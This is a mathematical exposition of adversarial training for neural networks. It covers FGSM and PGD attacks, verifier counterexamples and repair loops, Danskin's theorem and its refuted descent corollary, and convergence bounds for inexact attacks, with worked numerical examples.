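# Convergence of adversarial training with approximate attacks and verifier counterexamples

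## Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network resist adversarial examples, which are inputs the network gets wrong even though they differ only slightly from inputs it gets right. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input to raise the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is), and the network learns from the altered inputs instead of, or alongside, the originals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the method fast enough for routine use. They trained a network on an equal mixture of clean and altered images of handwritten digits, and its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

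The usual justification for adversarial training comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which describes the method as a way to minimize the worst-case loss. If that loss is small, no permitted alteration of the input can cause a large loss, including alterations from attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee depends on finding the worst case, which for a neural network means maximizing a function with many separate peaks. Practical attacks do this only approximately, so the justification needs a proof that training still works when the attack misses the worst case. A formal verifier, a program that either proves a fact about a network or finds a definite failure, might also be a better source of training inputs.

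### The objective and one round of training

Take n training points xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, and write ℓ(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with parameters θ on input x. Around each training point lies an allowed set: all inputs x′ within distance r of xᵢ. For images the distance is most often the largest change to any single pixel, so the allowed set is a box. The objective is to minimize over θ the function

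φ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ, x′, yᵢ) : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r }.

This φ is the robust loss. Finding the worst x′ at fixed θ is the inner maximization, and adjusting θ is the outer minimization. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) describes the problem as a sequential game in which the attacker moves second, after seeing θ. It notes that swapping the minimum and the maximum generally changes the answer for functions as irregular as a network's loss. φ averages over only the training points, so a low φ does not guarantee a low robust loss on new data.

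One round of training, in the form that Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, analyze, goes as follows:

1. With θ fixed, the attack A returns an allowed input xᵢ′ for every training point.
2. With those inputs fixed, the algorithm computes g, the gradient in θ of the average loss (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ′, yᵢ).
3. The parameters move to θ − ηg, where η is the step size.

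The next round attacks the new network afresh. In practice each round uses a small random batch of points rather than all n.

The gradient in step 2 treats the inputs xᵢ′ as fixed, although they depend on θ because the attack would have returned different inputs for a different network. By Danskin's theorem, this simplification is harmless when the attack finds an exact maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds for the networks they trained, and relied on experiments instead.

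### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes one large step:

x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y)).

The attack treats the loss as a linear function of the input. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, and the signs of the gradient determine which corner. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1, the attack is exact. It lowers the score y(w·x + b) by r times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the most any allowed input can lower it.

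Projected gradient descent (PGD; here it climbs the loss rather than descending it) takes many small steps of size α, and after each one it moves the input back into the allowed set if it has strayed outside:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here Π is the projection back into the box. For handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and r = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01, starting from a random point in the box. For small colour photographs they used 7 steps. Each step needs a new gradient, so PGD takes many times as much computation as FGSM.

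To examine how close PGD comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. For each image, the final losses were very close, although the runs ended at widely separated inputs. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find much higher losses, but they acknowledge that it does not exclude an isolated higher peak. Training also tends to use a less thorough version of PGD. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that people generally stop the inner maximization early, and they warn that a substantially suboptimal solution can send the outer minimization in a misleading direction.

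### The loss that training sees

An algorithm that trains against an attack never observes φ. It observes the average loss on whatever the attack returned,

L_A(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ′, yᵢ),

the training-attack loss. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, define it for any rule A that maps each training point to an allowed input. The rule may even leave the inputs alone, in which case L_A is the ordinary training loss.

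L_A(θ) is never above φ(θ). Each xᵢ′ lies in the allowed set of its training point, so its loss is at most the maximum over that set, and averaging over i preserves the inequality. The gap φ − L_A is the average amount by which the attack misses. If every returned input is a δ-approximate maximizer, meaning that its loss is within δ of the true maximum, then

φ(θ) − δ ≤ L_A(θ) ≤ φ(θ).

δ can be large, even for a single neuron. Let the neuron compute max(0, θx − 0.1) with θ = 4. The only training point is x = 0 with target 0, the loss is the squared error, and r = 1, so the allowed inputs run from −1 to 1. At x = 0 the neuron outputs 0, so the loss is 0. The loss is also flat there, so its gradient is zero and FGSM returns x = 0 unchanged, which gives L_A = 0. But the loss is largest at x = 1, where the neuron outputs 3.9, so the robust loss is 3.9² = 15.21.

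PGD started at x = 0 gets stuck in the same way, but a random start helps. From a start above x = 0.025, where the neuron is active, PGD follows the gradient to x = 1, but from a start below that point it never moves. A uniformly random start therefore succeeds about 49% of the time, and the chance that ten independent starts all fail is about 1 in 800.

FGSM's failure to find the maximizer also prevents the outer minimization from making progress. The gradient in θ is zero at the input FGSM returned, so θ stays at 4 no matter how many rounds follow. At the true maximizer, the gradient is 2 × 3.9 × 1 = 7.8, and one step with η = 0.1 would lower θ to 3.22 and the robust loss to 9.73.

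The attack in this example is weak from the outset, but in larger networks training itself can produce the weakness. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that the parameters influence both the loss and the quality of the attack, so a flexible enough network can reach a minimum of the FGSM training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that φ is near zero as well. Or its loss surface can become sharply curved near the training points, so that the linear estimate behind FGSM becomes inaccurate and the attack returns harmless inputs. The paper calls this second outcome a degenerate minimum and reports finding it in image classifiers trained at full scale.

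### Specifications, verifiers and repair

Formal verification starts from a yes-or-no requirement instead of a loss. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines a property as a set of inputs paired with a set of outputs. A network has the property if it maps every one of those inputs to one of those outputs. A specification is a set of properties. Local robustness, the standard example, has one property for each chosen training point xᵢ, which requires the correct class c to score at least as high as every other class on every input within r of xᵢ.

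A satisfaction function maps the network's output to a number that is non-negative exactly when the output meets such a requirement. For local robustness, Boetius and colleagues use the smallest value of (score of c) − (score of j) over all classes j. The term for j = c is zero, so the function is zero when the classification is right and negative otherwise, with more negative values for worse violations. Verifying a property then amounts to minimizing the satisfaction function over the allowed inputs. An input where it is negative is a counterexample.

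To see this on the neuron, let its output be the score of the wrong class and give the correct class a constant score of 0.5. The property now fails wherever 4x − 0.1 exceeds 0.5, so every allowed input above 0.15 is a counterexample. Search tools differ in which of these inputs they return, if any:

| Tool | What it guarantees | What it could return for the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | A genuine counterexample if one exists, otherwise a proof that there is none | Any x above 0.15 |
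| Optimal verifier | As a complete verifier, and the counterexample has the largest violation | x = 1, violation 3.4 |
| Early-exit verifier | As a complete verifier, but it stops at the first counterexample it meets | x = 0.16, violation 0.04 |
| Falsifier | Whatever counterexample it returns is genuine, but it may miss some | Nothing, if the falsifier is FGSM |

Boetius and colleagues count adversarial attacks such as PGD as falsifiers for local robustness. If a falsifier finds no counterexample, the property may still be false.

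Checking robustness is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are built from neurons like the one above, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts. A complete verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore prove P = NP. An incomplete verifier avoids this difficulty by replacing the exact problem with an easier relaxation, but it sometimes cannot decide whether a property holds. Many tools mix the approaches. NNV, an entrant in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), looks for counterexamples first and attempts a proof only if it finds none. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports counterexamples that violated a property on some hardware but not on other hardware, so whether a counterexample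 is genuine can depend on where it is run.

Counterexample-guided repair alternates between verifying a trained network and retraining it. If the verifier finds a counterexample, an input at which the network violates the requirement, the loop adds it to a list. It then retrains the network to do its original task as well as possible while meeting the requirement at every input on the list. The loop repeats until the verifier proves that no counterexample remains.

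*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) still uses such loops, built around two different verifiers, as baselines for a newer method. Unlike adversarial training, repair keeps the inputs from earlier rounds and treats each input as a constraint to satisfy instead of adding its loss to an average. Both differences matter for the proofs.

### Four meanings of "converges"

A proof that a training procedure "converges" may refer to any of four outcomes, and proving one does not necessarily prove another.

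Jin and colleagues prove convergence to a near-stationary point of φ, roughly a point where no direction in parameter space lowers φ by much to first order. Their bound includes a term proportional to δ. A near-stationary point can have a high robust loss. If the neuron's target is changed to 1, its bias to −5 and its weight to any number strictly between −5 and 5, it outputs zero on the whole interval and φ equals 1. Small changes to the weight or bias leave φ unchanged, so the point is exactly stationary, yet a weight of 0 and a bias of 1 would bring φ to zero.

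Zhang et al. and Gao et al. both use convergence to mean reaching a low L_A. Their results hold for any attack used in training, however weak, so they do not bound the loss that a stronger attack would find. The original neuron, with L_A = 0 and φ = 15.21, is consistent with any theorem of this kind. Showing that a low L_A implies a low φ requires a separate bound on δ.

According to the min-max justification, adversarial training should produce a low φ. Because φ is an average, a low value does not guarantee that there are no counterexamples, which is the condition for the repair loop to stop. If the loss is cross-entropy, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. At a counterexample, another class has a higher score, so the correct class has a probability below one half and the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. A robust loss of at most 0.69/n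 therefore rules out counterexamples around all n training points. With 1,000 points, that threshold is about 0.0007. Above it, one training point can have a counterexample even when the average loss is very low.

φ can be high even when there are no counterexamples. For example, a network that gives all ten digits the same score on every input satisfies local robustness as defined above, because ties count as correct. Its cross-entropy loss on every input is ln 10, about 2.30, which is no better than random guessing.

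## Danskin's theorem and the gradient of a worst-case loss

Danskin's theorem, an optimization result from the 1960s, gives the conditions under which adversarial training can hold the attack's inputs fixed and still obtain the true gradient of the robust loss φ. It also gives the slope of φ in each direction at points where φ has no gradient.

For a single training point with allowed set X and loss ℓ(θ, x′) on input x′, the robust loss is φ(θ) = max { ℓ(θ, x′) : x′ in X }. With n training points, the gradient of the robust loss is the average of the n single-point gradients.

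### The theorem and its proof

The slope of φ at θ in a direction d is the limit of

[φ(θ + td) − φ(θ)] / t

as t shrinks to zero through positive values. The restriction to positive values matters for functions with a kink. The function |θ| has slope 1 at zero in both directions, because it rises whichever way θ moves.

Mądry and colleagues state the theorem in an appendix, with three conditions:

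- X is nonempty and compact, which for a set of images means closed and bounded. The box around a training point qualifies.
- For every x′ in X, the loss is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇ℓ(θ, x′), taken in θ, is continuous in θ and x′ jointly.

Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a university lecture, adds that the loss itself must be continuous, which guarantees that a maximum exists. Under these conditions φ has a slope in every direction, and

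slope of φ in direction d = max { d · ∇ℓ(θ, x\*) : x\* is a maximizer at θ }.

Each input that attains the worst-case loss at the current θ gives a gradient of the loss with respect to θ. The slope in direction d is the largest inner product of d with any of these gradients.

The proof bounds the slope from below and from above. For the lower bound, pick any maximizer x\* at θ. After a move to θ + td, the loss at x\* is at most φ(θ + td), because φ is a maximum. At θ itself, the loss at x\* equals φ(θ). So φ rises by at least as much as the loss at x\* does:

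[φ(θ + td) − φ(θ)] / t ≥ [ℓ(θ + td, x\*) − ℓ(θ, x\*)] / t.

The right-hand side tends to d · ∇ℓ(θ, x\*) as t shrinks. This holds for every maximizer, so the slope is at least the largest of these inner products.

For the upper bound, let x_t be a maximizer at θ + td. The loss at x_t equals φ(θ + td) at θ + td and is at most φ(θ) at θ, so φ rises by at most as much as the loss at x_t does. By the mean value theorem, the rise in the loss at x_t, divided by t, equals d · ∇ℓ(θ + sd, x_t) for some s between 0 and t. Because X is compact, x_t converges to a limit in X along some sequence of t going to 0, and because the loss is continuous, that limit is a maximizer at θ. Since the gradient is jointly continuous, the inner products along this sequence converge to the inner product at this maximizer, which is at most the largest over all maximizers at θ. The upper and lower bounds are therefore equal,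 which proves the formula.

### A unique maximizer and a convex loss

If θ has only one maximizer x\*, the slope of φ in every direction d is d · ∇ℓ(θ, x\*). Then φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is ∇ℓ(θ, x\*), which is what adversarial training computes.

When the maximizer is inside X, its movement with θ does not change the robust loss to first order, because the loss is flat in x′ at its peak. For example, take ℓ(θ, x′) = θx′ − x′²/2, with x′ between −1 and 1 and θ strictly between −1 and 1. The maximizer is x′ = θ, so it moves as fast as θ does. The robust loss is θ²/2, with slope θ. Differentiating ℓ in θ with x′ held fixed gives x′, which also equals θ at the maximizer. On the boundary of X, the maximizer often does not move. For the single neuron of the previous section, it stays at x = 1 as θ varies near 4, so φ is (θ − 0.1)² there and its slope at θ = 4 is the 7.8 computed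 earlier.

If several maximizers share the same gradient, that gradient is still the gradient of φ. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020), a paper on image generators trained against an adversary, adapts a related result from economics, proving that the gradients in θ of φ and of the loss at a maximizer are equal wherever both exist. Danskin's conditions also limit how fast φ can change near any θ, which makes φ differentiable at almost every θ. The shortcut can therefore fail only on a set of parameters with zero volume. This set may still matter, because minimizing a maximum tends to push θ towards it by lowering the highest peak of the loss until it is level with the next highest.

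The other standard case is a loss that is convex in θ for every fixed input, as in logistic regression. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ is convex too. A convex function may have kinks, but at each point it has at least one subgradient, a vector v for which

φ(θ̂) ≥ φ(θ) + v · (θ̂ − θ) for every θ̂.

The gradient of the loss at any one maximizer x\* is a subgradient of φ, because the convex loss at x\* lies above its tangent plane and φ lies above the loss at x\*. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a stronger result, Danskin's theorem for convex losses, in which the set of all subgradients is the convex hull of the maximizers' gradients, meaning all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. The paper uses the theorem to study robust learning of a Gaussian distribution. It first reparameterizes the distribution because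 the loss is not convex in the usual mean and covariance.

So for a convex loss, one maximizer is enough to find a subgradient. But unlike a gradient step, a step against a subgradient can raise φ even when the step is small.

### The false corollary

Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that −∇ℓ(θ, x\*) is a descent direction for φ if x\* is any maximizer and ∇ℓ(θ, x\*) is not zero. They did not require the maximizer to be unique. If the corollary were true, an exact attack would guarantee that every small enough training step lowered the worst-case loss.

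Their proof applies the theorem to the direction h = +∇ℓ(θ, x\*). One of the inner products in the formula is h · h, so φ rises along h with slope at least ‖h‖². They conclude that φ falls along −h. This holds where φ is differentiable, because reversing the direction there changes the sign of the slope, but it can fail at a kink. Along −h, the slope is the largest value of −h · ∇ℓ(θ, x) over all maximizers x, and a maximizer other than x\* can make it positive.

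*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk et al., 2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample. Cevher, a coauthor, gives the simplest counterexample in his lecture. Let the loss be θx′, with x′ between −1 and 1. Its maximum over x′ is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every allowed x′, so every allowed x′ is a maximizer. Suppose the attack returns x′ = 1, where the gradient in θ is 1. According to the corollary, decreasing θ should reduce φ. But a step of any size η takes θ to −η and raises φ from 0 to η.

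A defender of the corollary could reply that θ = 0 is already the minimum of |θ|, so no direction could have lowered φ. The failure also occurs where descent is possible. Take two parameters and only two allowed inputs, x′ = 1 and x′ = −1, with the loss θ₁ + 3x′θ₂. The robust loss is

φ(θ) = θ₁ + 3|θ₂|.

When θ₂ = 0, the two inputs have equal loss. The gradient is (1, 3) at x′ = 1 and (1, −3) at x′ = −1. If the attack returns x′ = 1, training subtracts η(1, 3) from the parameters. θ₁ falls by η and θ₂ moves from 0 to −3η, so φ rises by −η + 9η = 8η. This holds for every positive η, so a smaller step size does not prevent the increase.

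This follows from Danskin's formula. The inner product of −(1, 3) with (1, 3) is −10, and with (1, −3) it is 8, so the slope is the larger value, 8. The step lowers the loss on the input it trained on by 10η but raises the loss on the other input by 8η, so φ, the larger of the two losses, rises by 8η. A step along −(1, 0) lowers both losses, and therefore φ, by η.

The corollary would hold if the inner problem were a minimization. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which studies attacks on inputs and on models, applies Danskin's theorem to a minimum over inputs. The slope of this minimum is the smallest of the inner products, so it is at most −‖∇ℓ‖² along the negative gradient at any one minimizer. Lowering a maximum requires lowering the loss at every maximizer, not just at one as with a minimum.

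Other papers repeated the claim or simplified the theorem behind it. *TEAM* (2020), which proposes an attack, says that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradients at inner maximizers correspond to descent directions. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states the theorem as an equality between the gradient of the maximum and the gradient at the maximizer, without requiring the maximizer to be unique, but warns that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, which solves the inner problem inexactly.

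### Ties and near-ties in trained networks

Whether the counterexample matters for real networks depends partly on how often several inputs share the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD repeatedly and reached similar losses, but the endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the box and lay in nearly perpendicular directions from the training image. The loss dipped in the middle of the line between two endpoints, so these were distinct peaks. In *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, Cevher also reports well-separated perturbations with similar losses and concludes that optimized perturbations are typically not unique.

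These experiments found peaks of similar height, but Danskin's formula uses only exact maximizers. If one peak is higher than the rest by any amount, φ is differentiable and the negative gradient at that peak is a descent direction. But a step in that direction may lower φ only if it is very small, and at ordinary step sizes a near-tie between peaks can raise φ almost as much as an exact tie. In the example, if θ₂ is 0.01 instead of 0, x′ = 1 is the unique maximizer, and its loss exceeds that of x′ = −1 by 0.06. A step of size η along −(1, 3) makes θ₂ negative once η exceeds about 0.0033, and the change in φ is then 8η − 0.06. Any η above 0.0075 therefore raises φ. At η = 0.1, the increase is 0.74, compared with 0.8 at an exact tie.

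### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues proposed a method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), that uses several maximizers at once. An appendix to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) sets out the procedure. For each batch of training points, it goes as follows:

1. Run the attack M times from different starting points, which gives M altered versions of the batch.
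2. For each version m, compute the gradient in θ of the average loss on it. Call this gradient v_m.
3. Find the weights α₁, …, α_M, non-negative and summing to one, for which v = α₁v₁ + … + α_M v_M is as short as possible.
4. Divide v by its length and move the parameters from θ to θ − ηv/‖v‖.

In the two-parameter example, the weighted averages of (1, 3) and (1, −3) form the vertical segment between them. The shortest vector on this segment is (1, 0), which gives each a weight of one half. Its negative, (−1, 0), is the descent direction found above.

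The shortest vector v works in general because v · v_m is at least ‖v‖² for every m. If this failed for some v_m, moving v slightly towards v_m would make it shorter, which contradicts the choice of v. If v is not zero, the slope of φ along −v/‖v‖ is the largest value of −v · v_m/‖v‖, which is at most −‖v‖, so φ falls in that direction. No other direction of unit length makes φ fall faster. For any such direction d, d · v is a weighted average of the slopes d · v_m, so the largest slope is at least d · v, which is at least −‖v‖. If v is zero, no direction lowers φ to first order and θ is a stationary point.

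This argument assumes that the M gradients represent all the maximizers. If every run of the attack in the example returned x′ = 1, DDi would move along −(1, 3) and φ would rise, just as with PGD. The assumption is harder to satisfy with larger batches. If each of 8 training points has two maximizers, the batch has 2⁸ = 256 combinations of worst-case inputs, and DDi samples only M of them. The doctoral thesis *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Latorre Gomez, 2023) lists the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training among its contributions. That description fits DDi when the sampled inputs represent all the maximizers, which PGD alone cannot guarantee.

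DDi also takes more computation than standard training, because each update needs M attacks and M parameter gradients instead of one of each. Finding the weights adds little, since that problem has only M unknowns.

Latorre and colleagues first compared DDi with PGD on a synthetic problem with two parameters, over 50 iterations, and reported that DDi gave better directions. This is expected, because the problem is small enough for the attack to find all the relevant maximizers.

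The second experiment trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Accuracy under attack rose faster with DDi than with PGD early in training, and training with DDi was more stable. In the abstract of the accepted paper, Latorre and colleagues limit the early gain to networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread over the current batch, so the loss on one image depends on the other images in the batch, and the inner maximization no longer splits into a separate problem for each image.

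Practical image classifiers of this kind normally use both ReLU and batch normalization. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that PGD training still performs better than DDi on such networks, and that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher remarks in a lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. So the experiments support the correction to the theorem, but give little reason to think that false descent directions hold back ordinary adversarial training.

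A later test on text classifiers is less favourable to DDi. *Extreme Miscalibration* trained a language model to classify film reviews, then attacked it by substituting words. The model classified 20.4% of the attacked reviews correctly with ordinary training and 61.1% with DDi, which used three perturbations per review and three PGD steps for each. Most of this gain was illusory, because DDi had made the model so confident (99.97% on average) that changing a word barely moved its probabilities, which left the attack unable to identify useful changes. *Extreme Miscalibration* then rescaled the model's confidence to a normal level, searched for adversarial examples on the rescaled model and tried them on the original, whose accuracy fell to 23.1%.

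They traced the overconfidence to the division by ‖v‖ in step 4, which makes every update the same length however small the gradient is. Ordinary training with the same division and no adversarial inputs reached an apparent accuracy of 53.0%, which fell to 21.4% after rescaling. Using five PGD steps in DDi instead of three raised accuracy after rescaling to 31.1%. Then increasing the number of perturbations from three to five gave 28.1%, a difference within the variation between runs. A more thorough inner maximization seems to have mattered more here than a larger number of gradients. The test is indirect, however, because training perturbed the model's internal representation of words while the attack replaced the words themselves.

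### Convergence without descent at every step

A step that raises φ can still be a good step. In the earlier example, φ = θ₁ + 3|θ₂|, if we start at (0, 0) with η = 0.1 and the attack returns x′ = 1, the first step leads to (−0.1, −0.3) and raises φ from 0 to 0.8. Now θ₂ is negative, so x′ = −1 is the only maximizer, with gradient (1, −3). The second step leads to (−0.2, 0), where φ is −0.2. If we keep using the gradient at a single maximizer, φ rises to 0.6, falls to −0.4, and continues to alternate. After every second step, the parameters are the same as they would be with DDi.

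For a convex φ, there is a general reason for this. Let v be a subgradient at θ, such as the gradient at any one maximizer, and let θ̂ be any point with a lower robust loss. Expanding the squared distance to θ̂ after a step, and using the definition of a subgradient, gives

‖θ − ηv − θ̂‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ̂‖² − 2η[φ(θ) − φ(θ̂)] + η²‖v‖².

The middle term reduces the distance, and for small η it outweighs the last term. So the step brings θ closer to θ̂ whenever η is less than 2[φ(θ) − φ(θ̂)]/‖v‖², even if φ rises. In the example, take θ̂ = (−10, 0), where φ is lower by 10. The first step raised φ by 0.8 but cut the distance to θ̂ from 10 to about 9.90.

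The inequality applies in particular when θ̂ is the minimizer. As θ approaches θ̂, the difference φ(θ) − φ(θ̂) shrinks, so the step size must shrink too. With a fixed step size η, training on |θ| from θ = 0 can alternate between 0 and −η forever. If the step sizes shrink to zero but their sum is infinite, and the subgradients stay bounded, the lowest value of φ found so far converges to the minimum. This procedure is the subgradient method, and Cevher's lecture presents adversarial training as a stochastic version of it, with random batches.

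The refutation therefore invalidates one argument for convergence, but another still holds when the loss is convex in θ. In that case, an exact attack that returns a single maximizer is enough for convergence, provided the step sizes shrink suitably. A network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the inequality does not carry over directly, and the convergence rates for networks depend on weaker substitutes for convexity.

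### ReLU units and inexact maximizers

Danskin's theorem requires the loss to be differentiable in θ at every allowed input. A ReLU unit computes max(0, u), which has no derivative at u = 0, so most ReLU networks violate this condition. The neuron with target 0 is an exception because squaring its output smooths out the kink. Mądry and colleagues argued that the points where the derivative doesn't exist have zero total volume (measure zero), so training will never encounter them.

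That would be a good answer if the attack returned random inputs. But an attack searches for peaks, and the peak can lie on a kink. Take the loss

ℓ(θ, x′) = x′ − 2 · max(0, x′ − θ),

with x′ between 0 and 1 and θ strictly between them. The loss rises until x′ = θ and falls afterwards, so the maximizer is x′ = θ and φ(θ) = θ, with slope 1. For each θ the kink is a single input, yet the maximizer sits on it for every θ. The loss has no derivative in θ there. Just below the kink its slope in θ is 0, just above it the slope is 2, and neither is the correct value of 1. Common deep learning software assigns ReLU a derivative of 0 at u = 0, so at the exact maximizer it would compute a gradient of 0 and training would stop, although φ could still fall.

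Liang and colleagues instead call for a more general version of the theorem, which covers losses that are not differentiable but whose rate of change is bounded near each point. This version replaces each gradient with a set of generalized gradients, which at the kink above is the interval from 0 to 2. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function, as in the networks where DDi did better, restores the original theorem's condition.

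The general version still requires an exact maximizer, which PGD is not guaranteed to find. Mądry and colleagues answer this objection by shrinking the allowed set. If PGD stops at a local peak, that peak is the global maximum within some smaller region around it. They apply the theorem to this region and conclude that training makes progress against an attacker confined to it. The conclusion is correct when the loss is smooth and the peak is unique in the region, but it applies to the worst-case loss over that region, not to φ. For the neuron with θ = 4, PGD started at x = 0 stays there, and the region could be all the allowed inputs below 0.025. The worst-case loss on that region is already zero, while φ is 15.21. Their experimental evidence has the same limitation, because the loss that fell steadily in their training runs was the training-attack loss L_A, which is measured on the inputs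 PGD finds.

The proof of Danskin's theorem fails when the attack misses the maximum by even a small δ. The loss at the returned input, which the lower bound uses, may then be δ below φ(θ). This adds an error of up to δ/t to the estimated slope, and the error grows without limit as t shrinks. The two-parameter example shows that the gradient can be badly wrong. At θ₂ = 0.01, the input x′ = −1 misses the maximum by only 0.06, but its gradient is (1, −3), while the gradient of φ is (1, 3). A step along −(1, −3) raises φ by 8η for every step size η. Moving θ₂ closer to zero makes δ arbitrarily small and leaves both gradients unchanged. A small δ therefore guarantees an accurate gradient only under further assumptions about the loss, such as a single, sharply defined peak in x′.

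## Approximate attacks when the inner problem is concave

As the two-parameter example showed, an attack that barely misses the maximum loss can give training the wrong gradient. The same happens with the simpler loss θx′, whose maximum over x′ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0.001, the loss at x′ = −1 is only 0.002 below the maximum, but its gradient in θ is −1, while at the maximizer x′ = 1 it is 1.

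The two inputs have nearly equal losses because the loss is almost flat across the interval. With enough curvature, any input whose loss is nearly maximal must be close to the maximizer. Subtracting x′²/2 gives the loss θx′ − x′²/2 from the previous section, whose maximizer is x′ = θ. An input at distance d from θ has a loss exactly d²/2 below the maximum, so an input with a loss 0.002 below the maximum is 0.063 from the maximizer. The gradient in θ is x′, so its error is also 0.063, instead of 2.

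The general condition is strong concavity. At a fixed θ, the loss is μ-strongly concave on the allowed set X if, for any two inputs x and z in X,

ℓ(θ, z) ≤ ℓ(θ, x) + ∇ₓℓ(θ, x) · (z − x) − (μ/2)‖z − x‖².

The inequality means that the loss lies below each of its tangent planes by an amount that grows with the squared distance from the point of tangency. Such a loss has a single maximizer x\*. No allowed move away from x\* raises the loss to first order, so setting x = x\* in the inequality shows that every δ-approximate maximizer lies within √(2δ/μ) of x\*.

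### The first-order stationary condition

Computing δ requires the true maximum, which the attack does not know. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a substitute that needs only the gradient at the returned input x. They call it the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

c(x) = max { (z − x) · ∇ₓℓ(θ, x) : z in X }.

This is the largest rise in loss that the tangent plane at x predicts anywhere in the allowed set. It is never negative, because z = x gives zero. If the loss is concave, the true rise is at most the predicted one, so δ ≤ c.

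For a box of radius r around a training point x₀, the maximum has a closed form. Write g for the gradient at x, and split z − x into (z − x₀) + (x₀ − x). Only the first part depends on z. Its inner product with g is largest at the corner whose signs match those of g, where it equals r times the sum of the absolute entries of g. Therefore

c(x) = r‖g‖₁ − (x − x₀) · g.

Suppose x₀ = (0, 0), r = 0.1, and the attack returns x = (0.1, 0.02), where the gradient is (3, −2). Then c = 0.1 × 5 − (0.3 − 0.04) = 0.24. The first coordinate contributes nothing because it is already at the right edge of the box. The second contributes all 0.24 because it could still move by 0.12, from 0.02 to −0.1, with a slope of 2 in that direction.

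Under strong concavity, a small c also means that x is close to x\*. Apply the defining inequality twice, once from x to x\* and once from x\* to x, and add the results. The losses cancel, leaving

μ‖x − x\*‖² ≤ ∇ₓℓ(θ, x) · (x\* − x) + ∇ₓℓ(θ, x\*) · (x − x\*).

The first term on the right is at most c by definition, and the second is at most zero because x\* is the maximizer, so x lies within √(c/μ) of x\*. If the gradient in θ changes by at most L times the change in the input, the gradient that training uses is within L√(c/μ) of the true gradient of the robust loss.

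### The convergence theorem

From this bound, Wang and colleagues proved that training converges even though the attack is inexact. The theorem, in a version that corrects a bug in the original proof, rests on three assumptions:

- The loss is smooth. Its gradient in θ changes by at most L_θ times the change in θ and by at most L times the change in the input. Its gradient in the input changes by at most L times the change in θ. (The paper allows different constants for the two uses of L, but they coincide if the loss is twice continuously differentiable.)
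- The loss is μ-strongly concave in the input on the allowed set of every training point.
- The gradient on a random batch, computed at the exact maximizers, has variance at most σ² around the full gradient.

Let Δ be the amount by which φ at the start of training exceeds its minimum, let T be the number of updates, and let K = L_θ + L²/μ. Suppose that every input the attack returns has a FOSC value of at most c, that η = √(Δ/(TKσ²)), and that T ≥ KΔ/σ². Then

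(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇φ(θᵗ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(KΔ/T) + 2L²c/μ.

The constant K comes from another consequence of strong concavity: when θ moves, the maximizer moves at most L/μ times as far. As a result φ has a gradient everywhere, and this gradient changes by at most K times the change in θ. Kinks like the one in |θ| cannot occur. The condition on T keeps η at or below 1/K, and each update then lowers φ, on average, by at least

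(η/2)‖∇φ‖² − ηL²c/μ − Kη²σ².

Since φ cannot fall by more than Δ in total, summing over T updates and dividing by Tη/2 gives the theorem.

Longer training shrinks only the first term of the bound, and halving that term takes four times as many updates. With L = 10, μ = 1 and c = 0.01, the second term is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, so the theorem cannot guarantee a typical gradient norm below about 1.4, however long training runs. Lowering this term to 0.01, which corresponds to a gradient norm of 0.1, requires an attack with c = 0.00005. If L_θ is also 10 and σ and Δ are both 1, lowering the first term to 0.01 as well takes 17.6 million updates.

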